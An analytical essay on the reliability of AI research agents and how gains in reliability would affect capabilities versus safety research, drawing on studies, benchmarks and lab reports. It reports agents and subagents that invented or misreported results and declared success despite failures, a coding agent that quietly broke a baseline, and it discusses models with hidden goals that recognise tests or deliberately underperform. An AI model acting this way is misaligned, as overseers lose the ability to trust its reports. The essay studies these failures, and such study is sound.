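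In 2024 Leeman, Schoop, Palgrave and colleagues concluded in *PRX Energy* that the A-Lab had not discovered any new materials. They argued that its automated X-ray analysis was unreliable. They also objected that the predicted compounds had each element in its own place in the crystal, whereas elements in real materials often share places. About two-thirds of the reported successes were therefore probably known compounds with a disordered structure. The A-Lab team defended the work as a demonstration of what an autonomous laboratory can do, but accepted that a person could analyse the X-ray data better.

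A-Lab's robots may have mixed and heated every sample correctly, but all 41 successes relied on the same predictions and the same method of identification, so they were not independent evidence. A-Lab predates today's AI agents, but an agent that runs hundreds of experiments through one faulty metric script would have the same problem.

### Where three of four projects broke

FabScore examines finished papers, so it misses projects that never produce one. Trehan and Chopra followed four projects from the initial idea. Gemini 2.5 Pro planned and evaluated the work, while Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the code. All three models were released in 2025.

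| Project | Where it ended | What went wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Teaching agents to communicate with unfamiliar partners in a card game | Running the code | The agent kept returning to an abandoned software library and wrote a simplified skeleton of the method |
| Planning ahead in a world with chance events | Evaluation | The agent replaced the planning method, and the test was so easy that both methods scored almost perfectly |
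| Training a model of the world on what an image model perceives | Evaluation | The plan used fixed recordings for a method that must learn by acting, and the code contained several serious bugs |
| Detecting attempts to get around a chatbot's safety training | Published | The agent ignored part of a data set, and a person had to spot meaningless output |

In two of the projects, evaluation exposed errors made much earlier. The third project's plan was unworkable before coding began. The coding agent then rebuilt the baseline in a different framework, fed it rewards of zero instead of the real ones, and cut the connection through which the new method was supposed to learn. The rebuilt baseline performed 95% below its published level, so beating it would not have been evidence that the new method worked.

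Each of these errors alone would have voided the result. A better coding agent that avoided all the bugs would still have carried out an unworkable plan. In the second project, even a faithful implementation would have been evaluated with a test that could not distinguish the two methods. Fixing one fatal error in a project with several brings a sound result closer but does not produce one.

The project that succeeded also went wrong at first. It initially tried to detect attempts to trick a chatbot by checking whether the chatbot's answers became inconsistent. When this method failed, an agent proposed studying why, and that study became the paper. Agents4Science accepted it after an audit of the code, as one of 48 papers chosen from 254 valid submissions.

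One success in four attempts is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 1% to 81%. The projects also differed in difficulty. After the earlier attempts, Trehan and Chopra chose the last one because it seemed easiest for the agents to complete. They also ended most of the failed experiments themselves, so the agents had few chances to recover.

Trehan and Chopra's evaluation agent noticed that the planning method had disappeared from the second project, but in other cases the agents declared success despite obvious failures. The researchers traced these errors to evaluations that relied on reports by the agent that ran the experiment and so repeated its mistakes. They recommend checking the raw logs.

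### Errors that agents repair and errors they pass on

An error can rarely be observed in isolation in a real project. In *OrchestraBench*, Chen, Gu and colleagues (2026) inserted known errors into a chain of arithmetic problems in which each answer was needed for the next. They had Claude Sonnet 4.6 work through the chain 30 times for each of five kinds of error, then presented the same calculations as a loan application passing through four departments.

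| Inserted error | Correct final answers, arithmetic | Correct final answers, loan application |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A tool fails | 100% | 70% |
| An instruction is ambiguous | 30% | 40% |
| The context contains false information | 0% | 0% |
| Two sources give conflicting results | 0% | 0% |
| The agent acts too early | 0% | 0% |

The agent noticed when a tool failed and did the calculation by hand, but when the context contained false information, it carried on and every later stage was wrong. Better agents may already have made many visible failures harmless, while silent errors still multiply along the chain.

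Using a stronger model didn't help much. Claude Opus 4.8 recovered from conflicting results in 10% of runs, but it handled ambiguous instructions worse than Sonnet 4.6. Claude Haiku 4.5, the smallest of the three, showed the same general pattern. These models were recent when tested, but newer ones have since replaced them at the frontier.

Retrying didn't fix the silent errors either. A retry helps if the agent made a random mistake, but not if it received a wrong number from an earlier stage, because every retry starts from that same number. The work has to go back to the stage where the error began.

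Finding that stage is difficult. *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (Yeh, Zhu et al., 2026) cites earlier tests in which leading reasoning models correctly identified the step that caused a failure less than 15% of the time. In the arithmetic chain, permission to correct errors helped little without a reliable reference. An agent with that permission recovered 67% of the time when it also received the true value from the previous stage, but only 8% of the time when it didn't.

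The experiment is weaker evidence of how often such errors occur in research, because the chain was built so that a wrong number would spoil everything after it, and one agent played all the roles. In a real project, a wrong value sometimes produces an absurd result that prompts someone to investigate, but the arithmetic chain offered few such clues.

### Working code and rejected papers

Even without serious bugs or fabrications, an agent can produce research that nobody wants. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested this with "shadow evaluations". They took the central questions of two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. An agent worked on each question without seeing the original paper, and one of that paper's authors reviewed the agent's work.

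One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control them. The other was how to detect when new data differ from the data that a model for making predictions from tables is suited to. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for model use, and additional computing for experiments.

The agents completed almost all of the engineering without help. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and produced finished papers. The researchers had to fix only a bug in the software that ran the agents. Before the test, nine of the eleven collaborators who answered the question had expected the agents to get stuck in errors they could not resolve.

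Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents had misrepresented their experiments in the papers. Subagents, copies that the main agent had assigned parts of the work, misreported or invented results five times. The main agent, which had been instructed to double-check their work, caught all five. This is encouraging evidence for checking each step, although the search of the logs may have missed other false results that got through.

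Both papers were clear rejections, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The reviewers objected to the choice of data, the weak experiments and conclusions that the evidence did not support. In the project on tables, the agent tested a few signals from inside the model and found that none worked. It then argued that no such signal could work, which the reviewer called "a huge leap".

The agents started with sensible ideas that resembled the human authors' own. But the agent in the project on personas settled on an approach after five hours, though it had planned to explore for 42. The agent in the project on tables tried six approaches and rejected them all within 14 hours, based on small experiments. It then spent most of the remaining time refining a paper about its negative result. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

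The AI reviewer built into the agents' own system never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds of revision. Its reviews included many of the objections that the human experts later made, but mixed them with minor complaints. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Both agents also gave too much weight to an outside AI reviewer that had given their early drafts favorable reviews.

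After each bad review, the agents revised only the text or the latest experiment, when the problem was the direction of the project. They could have given the question to a subagent with no memory of the failed approaches, but rarely did. A check therefore saves a project only if the agent goes back to the step where the problem began.

It is also unclear how good the AI reviewers were. Both papers deserved rejection, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have had the same record.

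To see how much depended on the model, Kirgis and colleagues repeated the project on tables with GPT-5.6 Sol and agent software, both from OpenAI. The new agent found better data, but it also ran weak experiments and made no original contribution. It had the opposite problem with its budget, spending all $3,000 in little more than two days.

The study covers only two research questions. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the questions in their own way. The agents had to submit a paper, so they could not report that they had failed. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace. They could not test Anthropic's strongest model at the time, Fable 5, because the company had limited the model's abilities in AI research. By December 2026, newer models had overtaken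 both models they used.

Few tests of whole projects show how much newer models have improved. The survey *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) lists several that researchers ran once, on models from 2024 and 2025, and reports finding no later results for any of them. In one test, reviewers judged a language model's research ideas to be more novel than human researchers' ideas. After experts carried out the ideas, that advantage disappeared and reviewers rated the human projects higher. Problems with an idea may become visible only after someone has carried it out.

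Poor judgment of this kind limits what better engineering can achieve. Suppose a project has nine engineering steps that each succeed 98% of the time, and the agent chooses a worthwhile direction in 5% of projects. About 4% of projects will then succeed. Perfect engineering would raise this to 5%, whereas choosing a worthwhile direction half the time would raise it to 42%. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why an agent can become much better at coding without producing many more good papers.

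More recent evidence comes from Epoch AI, which tests models on its own staff's work. In the first round, it gave six models 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported in October that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with an average score of 65%.

In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported a score of 82% for Claude Fable 5.2, while GPT-6.2 Astra remained at 65%. The two models are roughly level on Epoch's index of benchmark results, so the index does not reflect the large difference in how well they do this work. None of the six models in the November round met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task.

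An average score includes credit for partly correct work, but an employer usually needs every essential part of a task to be right. If a task had ten essential parts and a model got each right 82% of the time, independently, it would complete the whole task correctly only 14% of the time. At 65%, it would do so about 1% of the time. Epoch's standard may not work exactly like this, but a model can have a high average score and still produce almost no acceptable work.

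The newer models that Hong describes still had weaknesses like those in the shadow evaluations. On research tasks, they reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. A laboratory that asked one of these models to choose between the model's draft and a researcher's could therefore end up with the worse one.

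## What reliability gains would do to capabilities and safety research

A laboratory's output of sound research is the number of projects it finishes multiplied by Q. Suppose it has enough computing power to run the experiments for 100 twenty-step projects a year. As in the first example, raising the agents' per-step reliability from 0.95 to 0.98 by replacing them increases the number of sound results from 36 to 67. To get 67 from the old agents, the laboratory would need enough computing power for about 186 projects. Doubling the number of old agents would add nothing if they only proposed more experiments, because the laboratory would have no computing power left to run them.

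### Spare agents as checkers

Extra agents can also check the work of the others. Suppose they check every step and send back the ones that look wrong, and that, like the fallible checker described earlier, they accept 95% of correct steps and 20% of wrong ones. The table assumes that checks and retries use none of the computing power set aside for experiments, which is roughly true for code and analysis but not for training runs.

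| What the laboratory changes | Sound results from 100 projects |
| --- | --- |
| Nothing | 36 |
| Adds agents that propose more experiments | 36 |
| Raises per-step reliability to 0.98 | 67 |
| Adds agents that check every step and miss 20% of errors | 80 |
| Adds agents that check every step and miss 80% of errors | 42 |
| Raises reliability to 0.98 and adds the better checkers | 92 |

Even with a fixed amount of computing, adding agents can help more than improving them, provided that they catch most of each other's errors. Copies of one model may fail to do this because they may share blind spots. If they miss four errors in five for that reason, adding a large number of them yields only six more sound results.

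A single laboratory with more reliable agents could also take chips from its less reliable rivals, as in Kremer's result on capital, but the field as a whole could not gain chips this way.

### What limits a leading laboratory now

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, gives figures on the company's own research, which 杨 summarises in a Chinese news report, *Claude已“主导”Anthropic 26% AI研发工作，3万Agent同时上岗，RSI仍未实现*. Claude led about 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means that people gave high-level instructions and supervised while Claude did most of the work. Claude at least collaborated on more than 90% of the work, but it was not fully autonomous in any of the kinds of work the company measured. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own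 models.

About 30,000 agents were working at the company at the same time, so a shortage of agents probably isn't holding it back. People's time is more likely to be the limit, and The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* reports that human review of code had become a bottleneck.

Computing power is another constraint. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, calls it "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. But in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) also attributes most of the recent growth in capabilities to better algorithms, and discloses that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. A commenter replying to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, points out that the strongest models may still have used more. Both of Kaplan's claims can be true if the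 scarce computing power goes largely to experiments that find better algorithms, but his training figure doesn't show how Anthropic divides its chips.

METR, which measures time horizons, investigated Anthropic from August to October. According to a summary by Globaia, METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true factor were 1.3 or 3. It attributed roughly 80% of the speedup to help from AI and ruled out faster growth in training compute as a cause.

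That last finding suggests computing was not a rigid cap on progress. AI must have either saved researchers' time or made each experiment more informative, which a higher Q could do. The public evidence is not enough to tell which. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Most likely, computing and human attention both limit the laboratory today, and the supply of agents does not. None of these figures gives the share of the laboratory's results that are sound.

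### Software that speeds up its own improvement

In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson ask what would happen once AI could do all the work of AI research. Better software would let the same chips run more AI researchers, or cleverer ones, who could then improve the software faster. They call it a *software intelligence explosion* if progress keeps accelerating in this way with no new hardware. But improvements also get harder to find, which works against the acceleration.

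They illustrate the contest with a toy model in which each AI researcher writes one paper a month. Once the researchers have written enough papers, the software becomes twice as efficient, so the same chips can run twice as many researchers.

| Researchers | Papers for the next doubling, easier case | Months it takes | Papers for the next doubling, harder case | Months it takes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
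| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 | 1.5 | 6 | 3 |
| 4 | 4.5 | 1.1 | 18 | 4.5 |

In the easier case, each doubling takes three-quarters as long as the one before, and the model reaches infinite progress after eight months, though physical limits would intervene first. In the harder case, each doubling takes 1.5 times as long as the one before, so progress keeps slowing. Progress accelerates only if each doubling needs less than twice as many papers as the last.

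Outside the toy model, Eth and Davidson express this as r, the number of times software doubles when the total research done so far doubles. Progress accelerates if r is above 1. For image recognition, they cite an Epoch AI estimate of 1.4, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4. They raise their best guess to between 1 and 4, mainly to include new capabilities as well as efficiency. Because the historical gains came while researchers had ever more computing power for experiments, they then lower it to between 0.5 and 2, which leaves open whether progress would accelerate.

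The size of that last correction is still in dispute. Some algorithms help much more in large training runs than in small ones, so part of their measured benefit comes from growth in computing. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an invented example in which a company's new algorithms appear to make training about 3.3 times as efficient, but only 2.5 times if computing is held at the previous year's level. He considers the effect small, partly because he thinks companies measure progress every few months, when computing has had less time to grow. But in his one-year example the correction reduces r by about a quarter, which would lower an estimate of 1.4 to 1.1, close to the threshold.

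We can add reliability to the toy model by counting only sound papers. A one-time improvement in reliability then speeds up progress but doesn't change whether it accelerates. If Q rises from 0.36 to 0.67, every doubling takes 46% less time, so the easier case reaches its limit in 4.3 months instead of eight. The harder case still fizzles, because each doubling still takes 50% longer than the last.

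Reliability that kept improving would do more. In the harder case, the number of papers needed triples while the number of researchers only doubles, so sound output per researcher would have to rise by half with each doubling of software to keep the pace steady. Starting from a Q of 0.36, that can happen only twice before Q is too close to 1 to rise by half again. The ceiling disappears if the agents can keep moving to longer and more valuable projects, where halving the error rate can double the value of the work. Each doubling of software would then have to remove a third of the remaining errors. The historical estimates of r don't show whether it would.

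Eth and Davidson instead treat reliability as a way around the shortage of computing. Abundant AI labour could remove bugs and subtle design flaws before an experiment begins, then monitor the experiment and stop it once the important results were in. This uses spare agents in the same way as the table of checkers, and it depends just as much on what the copies miss.

### Limits on parallel work

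Millions of AI researchers would be of little use if they all had to wait for the same experiment. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, argues that the usual growth models overlook this constraint. A factory that doubles all its inputs can at least double its output by making the same goods twice. But a second copy of a discovery is worth almost nothing, so extra researchers help only if they can divide the work into different useful parts and combine the results.

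Trammell, head of economics at Epoch AI, identifies two obstacles. The first is serial depth, which means that some computations cannot start until others have finished. In his example, no number of engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to try an improvement before they can build on it. The second is coordination. Agents must avoid repeating each other's plans, learn from each other's results and spread themselves across promising directions.

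He calls the tools that ease these problems parallelization technology, with software for managing teams of agents as an example. In his model, useful research effort equals either the raw supply of researchers or the amount that this technology can absorb, whichever is smaller. What follows automation depends on how fast the technology improves:

- If it keeps up with the growing supply of research effort, the usual conclusions about an explosion still hold.
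- If it falls behind that supply but still outpaces technology in general, an explosion happens more slowly.
- If it improves only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making it accelerate indefinitely.

Automated researchers should be easier to coordinate than people, since new copies start with the same knowledge and can share code and logs. Trammell expects this to bring a large one-time gain but not to remove the limit. He says the relevant parameter has barely been studied. He suggests giving larger and larger groups of agents the same research problem for a fixed period, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and measuring the group size at which adding agents stops helping.

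When experiments must run in sequence, reliability matters because each failure adds another round of waiting. Suppose a discovery takes five rounds of experiments, each lasting two weeks and building on the one before. If each round works 80% of the time and the agents notice a failure as soon as the round ends, the discovery takes 12.5 weeks on average. If each round works 95% of the time, it takes 10.5 weeks. Agents with 80% reliability could cut the average to 10.1 weeks by running three attempts in parallel, which triples the computing used per round. Neither approach can bring the total below ten weeks, because that is how long five rounds take when none fail.

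The parallel attempts help only if they fail for different reasons. Trammell warns that copies of today's AI models have highly correlated biases, and that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to develop quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. If all three attempts at a round made the same mistake, the discovery would still take 12.5 weeks.

Errors also limit how many agents can build on each other's work. If an agent relies on ten findings by other agents, all ten will be correct 82% of the time if each is 98% reliable, but only 35% of the time if each is 90% reliable. Trammell doesn't make this argument, but it implies that reliability is a kind of parallelization technology. A laboratory whose agents fabricate results would have to recheck everything they share, and so would lose much of the benefit of having many agents.

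### Why safety research might gain more

More reliable agents would help AI companies make their models more capable and help researchers make them safe. The argument that safety research would gain more depends on how checking changes the benefit of reliability. In the earlier ten-step example, raising per-step reliability from 0.90 to 0.95 produced 6% more sound results per unit of work if someone checked every step, but 72% more if nobody did.

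Capabilities researchers have several checks that take little time or computing. A benchmark gives a score within hours. Kaplan notes that researchers can use training loss, which measures how well a model predicts text, to forecast a model's strength after its first stage of training. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from experiments that used less than a thousandth of its computing. If an agent's new training method contains a bug, the loss will often fail to improve, and the laboratory will drop the method.

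Suppose instead that an agent concludes that a model has no hidden goals. The model would behave well in tests if this were true, but also if it had recognised the tests, and test scores can't distinguish the two cases. A mistaken all-clear may also do far more harm than a failed attempt to improve a benchmark score, because a company might release the model because of it. If a false result does four times as much harm as a sound one does good, a ten-step study is worth acting on only if each step is at least 97.8% reliable.

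John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, is pessimistic about handing this work to AI. In *The Case Against AI Control Research* (2025), he argues that the main danger from early automated alignment research is "slop" rather than deliberate sabotage by an AI. Slop is research that looks good to the people in charge but doesn't solve the problem, and they then rely on it when they build something more powerful. This supports the claim that errors are especially harmful in safety research. It gives less support to the idea that fewer bugs would prevent that harm, since a bug-free project can still address the wrong problem.

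The philosopher Joe Carlsmith is more hopeful in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025). He separates empirical alignment research, where experiments provide feedback, from conceptual work, which people find much harder to evaluate. He argues that safely automating the empirical part would help with the conceptual part. He also takes seriously the possibility that an AI might deliberately do poor work, in which case its average error rate on ordinary tasks would reveal little about its reliability on safety research.

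More honest agents could help safety research even if they became no better at the work. Suppose an agent gets each of ten steps right 90% of the time. If it reports none of its errors, about 35% of its projects are sound. If it reports 80% of its errors and redoes each step until it has none to report, about 80% are sound. That is just enough to make a study worth acting on when a false result does four times as much harm as a sound one does good. Honesty would add less in capabilities research, where benchmarks would expose many of the same errors anyway.

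The steps of this argument have very different kinds of support.

| Step in the argument | Support |
| --- | --- |
| Reliability is worth more where nobody catches errors | Arithmetic, assuming independent errors |
| AI improves faster where programs can check its answers | Some measurements, with other possible explanations |
| Capabilities research has cheaper checks than safety research | Argument from examples |
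| False results do more harm in safety research | Argument |
| More reliable agents would speed up safety research more | Prediction from the steps above |

The measurements in the second row come from Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated*. It found that AI progress had sped up on three of four metrics, and that these three concentrate on programming and mathematics, where a program can easily check the answers. But AI companies had also targeted those areas. The fourth metric, which showed no acceleration, also involves programming, but it allows models only five attempts and no outside tools. All four metrics measure what models can do, not how fast a field of research advances with their help.

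### Replies from the capabilities side

Capabilities research is less well checked than the argument implies. Loss covers only the first stage of training, not the later reinforcement learning in which models learn to write code, solve science problems and behave as assistants. A benchmark score can be wrong for the same reason as the student's result, if copies of the test questions get into the training data.

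Long training runs are also fragile. The largest can occupy big data centres for months, and a laboratory may combine many changes in one run after testing each separately. If a run includes twenty changes and each has a 2% chance of a flaw that the small tests miss, only about two runs in three will have no such flaws. OpenAI's remark that capabilities advance "when all the steps go right together" describes this kind of work. Someone may notice that the finished model is disappointing, but by then the laboratory has already spent months on the run.

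Some safety research, however, is easy to score. In the Anthropic project where people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric, agents recovered 97% of the performance gap they were trying to close, while two human researchers recovered 23% in a week, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. On such problems, an agent can try many approaches and keep the best, so per-step reliability matters about as little as it does in well-checked capabilities work. But the researchers chose this problem partly because it could be scored, so the result is weak evidence of how agents would do on problems for which nobody knows how to write a rubric.

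Agents can also make some checks easier in both fields. Anthropic reports that success on CORE-Bench, which tests whether a model can rerun the code behind a published paper and confirm its results, rose from about 20% in 2024 to nearly the maximum fifteen months later. A safety team could have an agent rerun every study before relying on it. This would catch reported numbers that no run produced, but it would miss leaked test data, because a study with that flaw would still reproduce.

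The most important reply is that the same agents work for both fields, and capabilities research is much larger. 杨 reports that about 6% of Anthropic's research computing went to safety in one week of July 2026, or about 12% counting only AI-led research. Suppose a laboratory divides 1,000 units of work among ten-step projects and gives 6% to safety. The assumptions most favourable to safety are that every capabilities step is followed by a perfect check that takes no work, and that safety research has no checks.

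| Field | Sound results, q = 0.90 | Sound results, q = 0.95 | Increase |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Capabilities | 84.6 | 89.3 | 4.7 (6%) |
| Safety | 2.1 | 3.6 | 1.5 (72%) |

Safety research gains far more in proportion, but capabilities research gains three times as many results. If both fields had equally poor checks, both would grow by 72% and the ratio would not change. A laboratory that wanted to shift the balance towards safety would have more effect by changing the 6% than by improving its agents.

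Capabilities results can also improve the agents that produce them, as in Eth and Davidson's model, so even a small gain may compound. Errors in safety work may compound as well. According to The Decoder, Anthropic writes that it is least certain whether the alignment problem can be solved in the scenario where AI fully automates its own development, and that rare cases of misalignment could grow "more frequent but less understood". If each generation of models had a 95% chance of passing on its intended behaviour, and nobody noticed the failures, the behaviour would survive ten generations only about 60% of the time.

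Whether the proportional or the absolute gain matters more depends on whether capabilities research has to wait for safety research. At present it mostly doesn't. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that laboratories set limits based on training loss and other measurements, and commit not to cross each one until they reach a milestone in understanding and monitoring their models. Kaplan welcomes shared measures but sees three drawbacks to basing a limit on loss. Under Pachocki's proposal, a laboratory that had reached a limit could not use more reliable agents to build more capable models until its safety research caught up. Wrongly concluding that a model was safe would then be the most damaging error the laboratory could make, because it would allow work to continue up to the next limit.
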